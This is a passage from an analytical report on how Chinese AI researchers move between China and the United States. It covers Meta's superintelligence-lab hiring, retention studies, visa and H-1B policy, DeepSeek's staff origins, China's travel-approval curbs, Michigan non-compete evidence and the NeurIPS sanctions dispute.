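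Chong told AFP that outsiders would learn how widely China applied the rules only from actual cases. The first AI case could show whether the commerce ministry waits for a formal penalty before it bans someone, and whether it treats what an engineer says as an export. A ban on a famous founder would probably reach the press through colleagues or investors, as the restrictions on Manus's founders did. But the public might never learn of a ban on a little-known engineer, especially if the ministry withheld its reasons and the engineer hoped to get the ban lifted quietly.

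## American recruitment of Chinese AI researchers

Most Chinese researchers at American laboratories first came to the United States as students, and American visa policy affects that route far more than China's approval list does. Publicly known cases of American firms hiring AI staff directly from Chinese companies are rare, although commentators often explain China's travel curbs as a defence against poaching and usually point to American salaries. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers $100 million or more to join a new laboratory. Most of the laboratory's first recruits were Chinese, but they already worked for American companies, so no travel rule in China could have stopped them.

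### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

Meta began the hiring drive in June 2025 for a team that would try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was losing people to Meta and had no reason to understate the offers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said only a few leadership posts came with $100 million, and that this was the total package.

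Meta offered one of the largest reported pay packages to Pang Ruoming, who had led Apple's AI models team. Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026) reports that the package was worth more than $200 million and was tied to specific targets. Pang left for OpenAI about six months after joining Meta, so he probably received only part of it.

Even a small fraction of that sum would be a large raise for an engineer in China. The best-paid AI specialists there earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

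Zuckerberg named the laboratory's first 11 recruits in an internal memo. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all were immigrants and seven were born in China. The Philadelphia Inquirer found from their LinkedIn profiles that seven had earned their first degrees at Chinese universities before continuing their studies in the United States. Four had attended Tsinghua University in Beijing. Neither count shows how many were still Chinese citizens.

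*Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) lists where the 11 worked when Meta hired them. None came from a Chinese firm. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company.

A Tsinghua graduate working at OpenAI in San Francisco does not need the Chinese government's permission to take a job at Meta. The risk of an exit ban might discourage Chinese citizens from visiting home, but it would not prevent them from moving between American employers.

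The rest of the laboratory seems to have followed the same pattern. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* describes a staff list that circulated online in July 2025. According to the list, half of the team came from China, and three-quarters had been hired from OpenAI, DeepMind or Scale AI. Nobody has confirmed the list, but it fits what is known about the first 11.

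Meta continued this kind of recruiting in June 2026, when it hired Dawn Song, a computer security professor at the University of California, Berkeley, along with colleagues from Song's startup. Song studied physics at Tsinghua but had been in the United States since the 1990s. Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* adds that Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team behind Google's Gemini models, had reportedly moved to Meta some months earlier.

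Meta was paying largely for experience gained at American laboratories. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that jobs at companies such as Google and OpenAI give researchers practice on some of the world's largest computing systems. Few engineers in China have had that practice, and their skill with weaker hardware is less useful to a company with as many chips as Meta.

The recruits were also hard to keep. One of the 11, Yu Jiahui, announced in August 2026 that they were leaving Meta after 14 months to start a company. 凤凰网 speculated that Yu was very likely among those offered $100 million.

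### Hires made directly from Chinese companies

The clearest example of an American company recruiting from a Chinese one is Meta's reported hiring of Hui Binyuan, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen Code, a set of models for programming. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Hui left Alibaba's Qwen team in January 2026. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* says Hui reportedly joined Meta, and Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* states this as fact. Tech Buzz China (2026), which publishes profiles of Chinese AI researchers, lists Hui as a senior research scientist at Meta. These accounts are consistent but may share a source.

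Hui earned a master's degree at Tianjin University, interned at Alibaba and joined the company after graduating. Meta therefore hired someone whose career began in China, rather than someone already established in California. Officials may fear that American companies will hire more people trained by Chinese firms in this way.

Hui left at about the time the travel approval requirement, which reportedly covers Alibaba, may have begun. The head of a team building coding models would seem important enough to be on the list. Hui may have left before officials began applying the rule to companies like Alibaba, may not have been on the list, or may have received permission. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

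Two other cases are less clear. Qiao Siyuan, a core member of the ByteDance Seed team that builds the company's large models, left for Meta in November 2025 after less than a year. Jiang Lu, who joined ByteDance in February 2024 and led its research on AI video generation, went to Apple in 2025. Both had worked at Google before ByteDance, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025).

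Neither of them necessarily left China to take the new job. ByteDance has operations in Silicon Valley, and zhangxinyue (2025), also writing for TMTPost, describes Chinese technology firms competing for staff in the United States. An engineer could move from Google to ByteDance and then to Meta without leaving California. The approval list would affect that engineer only if they worked in China or travelled there.

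More ByteDance staff may have moved to American companies. According to Inside Telecom's *US, Chinese Big Tech Emptying Employee Labs of AI Startups*, nearly 70 people reportedly left Seed, with many joining Tencent and others going to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple. Inside Telecom is a trade site and a weak source for this. The group probably includes Qiao and Jiang. ChinaTechNews reports that roughly 30 of those who left went to Tencent, which is close to half of the group.

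The public record therefore contains one well-documented hire of a researcher who had trained and worked in China, and two hires of former Google staff from a Chinese company with offices in California. The true number is surely higher, because journalists follow team leaders and rarely notice when a junior engineer changes jobs. But it would be hard to hide the departure of many senior people, because their colleagues, recruiters and rivals talk to the press.

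ByteDance has hired from Google and lost people to Meta, so the claim in Fortune (2026) that Chinese laboratories "are not competing for the same talent pool" as American ones is too strong in its case. The claim fits DeepSeek better, because DeepSeek has hired mostly researchers without foreign experience.

Employment contracts do little to explain why direct hires are rare. Chinese companies use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for some time after leaving. Alibaba took a former technical head, Zhou Chang, to arbitration over one after Zhou joined ByteDance in 2024. But California courts generally refuse to enforce these agreements, so an engineer who moved there might run less legal risk than one who joined a competitor in Beijing.

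The fear that American companies will recruit Chinese AI researchers is not irrational, even though there are few past cases, because Chinese models are now close to American ones and American companies can pay much more. If officials wanted to stop a wave of direct hiring, they acted before it began. Meta's purchase of Manus would have brought Meta a whole team with Chinese roots, but that team had already moved to Singapore.

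### How many leading researchers have stayed in America

The best evidence on whether Chinese researchers remain in the United States comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The study began with an older sample of 675 researchers whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Of the 675 researchers, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019.

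By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were university professors and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

The result is striking because these were difficult years for Chinese scientists in the United States. Many in other disciplines returned to China, and the pandemic cut off travel between the two countries. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes Sheehan calling the American record of keeping AI researchers "honestly quite surprising".

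The study covered only 100 people, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. It also used first degrees to identify origin, an imperfect measure that misses people who left China as children. The most important limit is that everyone in the group had reached the United States by 2019. The study therefore measures how well the country keeps people who have built a life there, not whether young researchers in China still want to come or can get visas.

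Of the ten who returned, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Even a low rate of return can matter a good deal to China when those who return are unusually influential.

### Where conference authors trained and work

The sample came from the Global AI Talent Tracker. The Paulson Institute, an American organisation concerned with US–China relations, built the tracker to follow top researchers from university to work. The institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* explains that its researchers chose NeurIPS because the conference is highly selective and focuses on the areas behind the modern AI boom. The institute repeated the exercise with the 2022 conference. The table combines figures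 from Sheehan and Zhuang with one from KrASIA. The last entry for 2022 is an estimate calculated from the others.

| Among the top authors sampled at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked or studied at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked or studied at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Share of those at American institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
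| Share of those with a first degree from China who were at American institutions | 56% | About a third |

The last two rows show that American institutions became more dependent on researchers educated in China, even though a smaller share of those researchers chose America. Both were possible because China was producing many more top authors. In each year, Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions made up about 16% of all the authors sampled. Most of the growth in Chinese-educated authors came from people working in China.

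This is the best evidence that the United States is missing part of the next generation, but it is four years old and predates the boom that followed ChatGPT, the success of DeepSeek and all the reported travel curbs on private AI staff. A more recent count by *The Economist*, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), covers NeurIPS up to 2025 and shows the United States and China in the lead. However, it records only where each paper's first author works, so it cannot distinguish a Chinese graduate at Stanford from an American one.

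### The 89% fall in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of findings from the 2026 AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This seems incompatible with the Carnegie study, in which 87 out of 100 people stayed.

The chapter behind the summary differs slightly, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures net flow, the number of people who move into a country minus the number who leave. A fall in net flow can mean that fewer people are arriving, more are leaving, or both. The American figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, when slightly more people were still arriving than leaving.

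If the summary uses the same series, its percentages imply a net flow of roughly 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. In that case, the number rose for some years before falling sharply, rather than declining steadily since 2017. The chart shows twelve-month rolling averages, so 26 probably means people per month, or around 300 a year. The same dataset identifies 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States.

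A more serious limitation is that the data may not count researchers who move from China to the United States as arrivals. The data come from Zeki, a company that uses research papers, datasets and new models to identify AI talent outside China, and the report does not chart flows for China. The 89% fall is evidence that the United States has become less attractive or less accessible to AI talent in general, but it does not measure how many Chinese researchers have stopped coming.

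The figures conflict much less than they appear to because they cover different groups. Carnegie followed a small group of established researchers and found that most had stayed in the United States. The Paulson Institute compared two groups of authors and found that more of China's best researchers were working in China. The AI Index tracked a far larger and less select group, mostly from other countries, during a year in which migration to the United States fell sharply. A country can keep nearly all of its senior Chinese researchers while admitting fewer young ones, and the effect on its laboratories might not become obvious for a decade.

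Beijing's older problem was losing students, who left before they knew any company's secrets. The approval list reportedly covers people who already do important work, so it does not stop students from leaving. Better universities and jobs in China have probably kept far more researchers at home than travel controls have.

### American barriers to the same people

The United States has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and stay. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trump Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* describes China as the largest source of high-level foreign talent in American science and engineering, and explains how the first Trump administration made it harder for that talent to come.

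From 2018, the US government restricted visas for Chinese students and discussed banning these students completely. Sheehan and Zhuang report that long delays in visa renewals left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In May 2020, a presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian technology for its military. President Biden kept the proclamation, which has no expiry date.

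Since then, US officials have sent contradictory signals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. These statements are little help to a student choosing between a doctorate in Beijing and one in California, who has to plan for five or six years.

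Companies use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreign workers. On 19 September 2025, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The requirement was to last twelve months unless the president extended it. In October 2025, the immigration service said the payment would not apply to people already in the country who changed to an H-1B from another status, such as a student visa.

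Because of that exemption, a company that recruits a new Chinese graduate from Stanford can avoid the fee, while one that recruits an engineer from Hangzhou has to pay it or find another kind of visa. The fee therefore falls on hires made directly from China, which Beijing also wants to prevent. Meta would hardly notice the fee when hiring a researcher on a package worth tens of millions of dollars, but a startup or a university might give up on the hire. Metz and Tan report that Meta received approvals for around 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, though that figure covers all nationalities and all kinds of skilled work.

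Investigations have affected people who already had visas. The Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in this period collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Engineers described customs officers confiscating and searching their electronic devices, or those of friends and colleagues. Prosecutions for theft of trade secrets continued after the programme ended, and ending it may not have restored trust.

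Export controls are the main legal limit on Chinese researchers' work inside AI companies. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work with certain chip designs. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw that rule. Laboratories can also restrict access themselves, and outsiders seldom learn how.

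Some Chinese researchers object to their employers' attitudes more than to any rule. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," Yao wrote in a blog post that Metz and Tan quote. Yao moved to another American company, so the United States did not lose a researcher.

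Many others avoid leaving the United States, even for a short trip, because they fear that American officials will not let them back in. A Chinese engineer in California may decline an invitation to a meeting abroad for this reason, while one in Hangzhou may decline the same invitation because of China's travel curbs.

### Security, and the charge of doing Beijing's work

American officials can cite real thefts. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese national, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Metz and Tan cite a hacker who entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. This is weaker evidence for restricting staff, because a hacker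 can break into a network without an employee's help.

People with family in China may also be vulnerable to pressure. An engineer with no sympathy for the Chinese government might still hand over information if officials threatened a parent's job or refused to let a sibling travel. Background checks can miss this risk, because the engineer may have done nothing wrong before the threat. American universities also risk training future competitors, as Carnegie Mellon did when it gave Yang a doctorate.

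These arguments make a stronger case for protecting particular secrets than for turning away students. A first-year doctoral student has no access to a company's model weights. A laboratory can limit which employees see its most valuable files, record who copies them and investigate unusual downloads. Such controls would have been more useful against Ding than a visa restriction, and they also work against thieves who are not Chinese.

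Sheehan argues that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Metz and Tan that analysts see a wider crackdown as "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". The data support both views. In 2022 more than a third of the top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, and in the Carnegie sample those who stayed outnumbered those who went to China by almost nine to one.

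Refusing US visas to gifted Chinese graduates arguably helps China keep its AI talent, without Beijing bearing any of the blame. The effect probably reaches beyond the people on China's approval list, because visa rules apply to thousands of students whom no Chinese agency has yet identified as important. Li, an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, expects elite researchers and founders to keep finding ways across borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs become less mobile.

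Many Chinese graduates would stay at home even if visas were easy to get, because they can now do leading work in their own language. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study, which argues that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap with China because China now produces researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. By the same reasoning, easier visas would mainly help America recruit those who still want to come.

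Governments have narrower ways to protect their investment in training. A proposal published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs urges them to take seriously the risk that researchers will leave, without judging anyone by nationality or ethnicity. When a government pays to train someone in a strategic field, it could ask for a cooling-off period before certain jobs, repayment, or reports on later employment. Researchers would still be free to leave, but a strict cooling-off period would resemble the Chinese controls that the proposal criticises, and students with several offers might choose a country without one.

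## Hiring and keeping AI researchers inside China

Chinese AI companies could fill most of their research posts from Chinese universities even without recruits from abroad. But the minority of their researchers with foreign experience includes many of their most accomplished people, who also have the best job options elsewhere. If the travel approval requirement makes working in China less attractive, companies will probably see the effect first in this group.

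### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

The most detailed evidence on a single company's staff is about DeepSeek. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for the affiliation histories of the 223 people credited on the company's first five research papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them.

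Of those 201 researchers, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49, about a quarter, had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. By 2025, 171 of the 201 were in China and 15 were in the United States.

OpenAlex has probably confused some of those 15 with other researchers of the same name, in which case the study overstates their foreign experience. Their supposed current employers include a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company in Princeton, which are unlikely employers for developers of a Chinese language model. The study could also understate foreign experience, because someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything might appear never to have left China. And not everyone credited was a researcher. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, credited 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business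 and compliance.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Because the other 85 have no known affiliations, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

The update found 80 authors with American experience, about 30% of those with known affiliations. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. Thirteen authors had spent five years or more in the United States. Most of those had also returned, and people who had stayed longer were no less likely to go back.

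DeepSeek can evidently find most of its staff in China, but the researchers it has relied on longest are more likely to have worked or studied abroad. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten are known to have had purely Chinese careers.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a similar shift across the wider field. According to the Carnegie China study it covers, 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua lead the study's ranking of where these researchers work. These figures predate the reported 2026 curbs, so they can serve as a baseline but don't show the curbs' effects.

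Chinese companies could not easily replace returnees with foreigners. China has introduced a visa for scientists and generous research grants over the past two years. But The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way.

### What draws researchers back

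Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, could easily have stayed in the United States. Yang had worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and Google Brain and co-written two influential papers on language models. 凤凰网, retelling a Bloomberg article in November 2026, reports that when Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive replied that Yang could work in Apple's Beijing office. Yang instead started a company, which investors valued at $35 billion by the summer of 2026.

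Others returned to China for more personal reasons. One researcher lived apart from their spouse while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later joined Z.ai, one of China's leading model developers. "I came back for my wife," the researcher said on a podcast.

Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for China in 2020. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Zhu moved because China offered a lavishly funded research institute in Beijing, and because in the United States Zhu's ideas were on the margins of the field and being Chinese had become a source of suspicion.

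The government has been trying to recruit scientists from overseas since 2008, when it launched the Thousand Talents Plan. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, says local governments then raced to set up their own schemes. It adds that China appeals to researchers' cultural identity and offers them higher social status and a part in national development. A version of the plan for younger scientists provides more funding and larger teams. Shenzhen gives eligible founders up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and Beijing's Yizhuang district offers housing, offices and capital.

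More scientists have returned over the same period, although it is hard to tell how much the schemes contributed. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counted 31 returnees across all sciences in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The strongest researchers also became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones. Only 12% of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China in 2019, according to an analysis by *The Economist* summarised in AI Domain News' *The great AI return* (2026). The share was higher by 2025.

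Some returnees split their time between China and another country. Guo Yichen, who studied at Berkeley and Harvard, moved to Singapore three years ago to found CapGo, which uses AI to build websites, and now spends half the time in Beijing. Guo told Bloomberg that an American education matters more in China to investors, local governments, employees and customers. Living this way would be difficult if an official had to approve every trip.

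### How the curbs could backfire

When the rule became public in May 2026, *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, from the German technology site heise, warned that the requirement might deter the specialists China needs. The article also suggested that some people would go abroad earlier to keep an international career open. Both are predictions, and they depend on how people at different career stages respond.

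Researchers already abroad might hesitate to return. Moving home is less risky if they can leave again when the job disappoints them or the company fails, but once they are doing important work in China, the authorities might add them to the approval list. According to the article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, for ambitious scientists, returning "can mean losing the freedom to leave".

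The curbs might lead ambitious graduates to leave China sooner. The authorities have little reason to put a student on a travel restriction list, but they might well add the same person six years later, after that person has led the training of a major model. Anyone who thinks they may want to work abroad one day therefore has a reason to leave early in their career. A company that loses people this way will not know which of them would have become its best researchers.

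Others might stay in China and avoid sensitive work. An engineer could build a shopping assistant instead of training a frontier model, or turn down a promotion that would attract officials' attention. The company would keep the employee but lose some of their most valuable work. This would be the hardest effect to detect, because nobody would have resigned or refused a job offer.

How strongly a person reacts to the curbs should depend on how likely they think they are to end up on the list and how much they value being free to leave. Multiplying the two gives the person's expected loss from the curbs, and subtracting that loss from the value of a Chinese job gives the job's value under the curbs. The figures below are invented and are in millions of yuan a year. A job's value includes pay, access to computing power, being near family and anything else the person cares about.

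| Invented example | New graduate | Experienced engineer | Project leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the Chinese job without the curbs | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Chance of ending up on the list | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| Worth of being free to leave | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Expected cost of the curbs | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Value of the Chinese job with the curbs | 1.49 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Value of the best job abroad | 1.4 | 5 | 12 |

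All three would choose China without the curbs, and only the project leader takes the job abroad because of them. The company in China could win the leader back by raising the value of its offer by at least 1.8 million yuan. The curbs might therefore raise pay for senior researchers but keep few people away from China.

The graduate's cost looks trivial because it covers only the first job. A graduate who sees a one-in-ten chance of becoming a project leader would expect to lose 0.48 million yuan a year at that stage, about a third of the first job's value. Some would ignore a loss so far in the future, but others would respond by applying for a doctorate in California.

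Because the list is secret, people have to guess their chances of being on it. Researchers who have just read about the curbs, or whose colleague has been refused a trip, may greatly overestimate the risk. The curbs also extend to some executives' spouses and children, which makes the freedom to leave more valuable because a whole family may lose it.

### Why many may come anyway

The freedom to leave would be worth much less to many researchers than is assumed in the table. Someone who wants to live in China permanently would mostly need permission for conferences and holidays, and officials may approve nearly all of those trips. Most people who work in AI will also never be important enough to be on the list.

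Working in China still has its attractions. AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*, which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that recruiters say pay in China can be higher after taxes and living costs. Some returnees also mentioned safety, infrastructure and their children's schooling. Large companies can also offer plenty of computing power. Guo said that some fellow founders had given up their startups and joined big technology firms for the steady salary and the computing power.

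The United States has also become a less attractive alternative. Visas and permanent residence are less certain, and some Chinese engineers there already avoid trips abroad for fear of not getting back in. These engineers might even travel more easily if they returned to China, as long as they stayed off its travel-restriction list.

These replies are convincing for graduates with good offers at home and for people whose families are in China. They are weaker for an established researcher whose spouse has a career in California and whose children go to school there. That researcher would place a high value on the freedom to leave, and would also be among the most likely to be put on the list.

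### What happened when Michigan began enforcing non-compete clauses

No study has yet measured how China's curbs affect recruitment. The nearest evidence comes from American research on non-compete clauses, which usually last one or two years. Like the curbs, these clauses are meant to protect what skilled people know by making it harder for them to leave.

Michigan provided a natural experiment on non-compete clauses. The state had banned them since 1905, but in March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently without noticing, as part of a wider reform of antitrust law. Lawyers soon told their clients that the clauses had become enforceable. Since the repeal was an accident, it was unlikely to be a response to conditions in the job market.

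*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors in Michigan, which had stopped restricting non-compete clauses, with inventors in states that still restricted them. It identified job changes from the employers named on successive patents. Job changes in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, according to Marx and Fleming's review, *Non-compete Agreements*. An earlier draft (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was stronger for inventors with a narrow technical specialism, which many AI researchers also have.

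The clauses kept people at their companies but also drove some out of the state. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) counted moves to states that did not enforce non-competes. Before the change, 24 of every 10,000 patents by Michigan inventors indicated such a move, compared with 32 afterwards. In the comparison states, the figure fell from 20 to 13. The result held without moves to California, and there was no similar effect among inventors who moved to another state within the same company.

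The best-connected inventors were the most likely to leave. Among those with more collaborators than average, the Michigan figure rose from 21 to 51 per 10,000, while among the rest it fell slightly, from 25 to 22. Highly cited inventors were also disproportionately likely to leave. But very few people moved in any one year, so the study's term "brain drain" overstates the effect.

Some evidence also suggests that non-competes lead people to avoid certain work. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, a branch of AI. Of those who had signed a non-compete and later changed jobs, a quarter left the industry. They reported lower pay and fading skills. None of their former employers had sued them, so the fear of a lawsuit had been enough to make them leave. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found a similar pattern among technical workers across Michigan,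 who became more likely to switch industries and earned less when they did.

### How far the Michigan evidence applies to China

The finding that applies best to China is that people respond to a threat even when nobody has carried it out. Speech recognition engineers changed careers because of what a former employer might do. Chinese researchers have more reason to be cautious, because they face a government rather than a company and cannot read the rule or find out whether it covers them.

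Unlike a non-compete clause, however, the travel approval requirement does not stop people from joining a rival within China, so Chinese companies can still recruit from one another. More than 100 senior AI staff left China's largest internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to a count reported by ChinaTechNews. A Michigan lawyer recalled that employers there grew less fond of non-competes once they realised that the clauses also made it harder for them to hire.

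An inventor in Detroit could avoid a non-compete by taking a job in California, but a Chinese researcher already on the approval list cannot avoid the travel curbs by moving abroad, because leaving the country requires permission. The finding that people stayed with their employers is a better guide to how researchers on the list will respond, while the finding that people left the state is more relevant to those who expect to join it. A government could therefore keep nearly all of its current leading researchers and still lose more of the next generation.

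A similar fear would probably lead fewer people to leave China than Michigan, because moving from Michigan to California requires no visa or second language. But a non-compete usually expires within two years, while names may stay on the approval list indefinitely, which gives people more reason to leave before they are listed.

The Michigan studies provide little evidence about returnees. They followed inventors who were already in the state and did not measure how many outsiders had turned down jobs there. Marx and colleagues found that new arrivals did not make up for the departures, but that could be true even if nobody was deterred from moving there. The claim that Chinese researchers abroad will hesitate to come home therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

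### Evidence since May 2026

By early December 2026, no researcher appears to have been publicly reported as declining a Chinese job or leaving China early because of the curbs. Such cases would be easy to miss, because a person who turned down an offer would gain little by announcing the reason, especially if they had relatives in China, and the company would not want to publicize it.

Scientists have continued to move to China. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists who had left American posts for China that year. One was Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control, who joined Zhejiang University. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), published in July, includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of the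 first plant-identification app.

These moves are weak evidence about AI companies. Both counts start in January, so they include people who decided to move before Bloomberg reported the requirement. Most people on the July list went to universities, and few work on large language models. The counts suggest China still attracts accomplished scientists, but a researcher considering an offer from DeepSeek has more reason to worry about the approval list than a chemist does.

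ChinaTechNews reports that experienced staff are leaving China's large internet companies to start specialised businesses, join rival laboratories or introduce AI in traditional industries. Allen, a recruiter of Bosi Talent, gives a commercial explanation: fewer companies are training general-purpose models from scratch, and only about a dozen in the country can keep paying for it, while demand for AI applications has grown rapidly. This explanation does not involve travel restrictions, though the moves could look like people avoiding sensitive work.

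Studies of conference authors are unlikely to show an effect from the curbs before 2027, because most researchers who presented papers in 2026 had chosen their employers before May. By then, it will be hard to separate the effect of the curbs from those of changes in American visas and Chinese pay. A clearer sign would be returnees asking Chinese companies for jobs in Singapore instead of Beijing or Hangzhou, since they would be accepting the employer and the pay but avoiding the place where they could lose the freedom to leave.

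## Conferences, joint research and safety talks

A researcher on the approval list can publish from China but needs permission to travel abroad to meet foreign readers. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, its first meeting since Bloomberg reported the travel approval requirement. The requirement's effect on Chinese attendance will be hard to isolate, because Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott in March in a separate dispute over American sanctions.

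### Three sites, none of them in China

The main NeurIPS conference runs in Sydney until 12 December, with smaller satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single topic, and placed more than half of them at the satellites, with 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. The other 48 are in Sydney.

Having three sites helps a Chinese researcher who cannot get an American visa or fears trouble at the American border. It helps much less if the researcher is on the approval list and needs permission to travel to any of them. Australia and France both have extradition treaties with the United States, so officials who worry about another arrest like Meng Wanzhou's would not consider either country completely safe.

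Chinese institutions are central to NeurIPS. They accounted for 28% of the top authors sampled in 2022, and the share of papers with at least one author in China was probably higher, since many papers have authors in several countries. The 2026 organising committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba. NeurIPS also relies on Chinese researchers to review papers, which they can do without travelling.

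### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

The foundation that runs NeurIPS must obey American sanctions law. On 23 March it released an author handbook that linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow.

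OFAC keeps several lists with different consequences. Americans are barred from almost all business with people and companies on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). A separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military or surveillance links mainly stops Americans from investing in them. The search tool returns names from both lists, so an author who followed the link could conclude that NeurIPS would reject a paper from any company in the results.

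The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database lists dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the handbook seemed to exclude their collaborators too. A university professor who had written a paper with a Megvii engineer therefore had reason to worry about being excluded.

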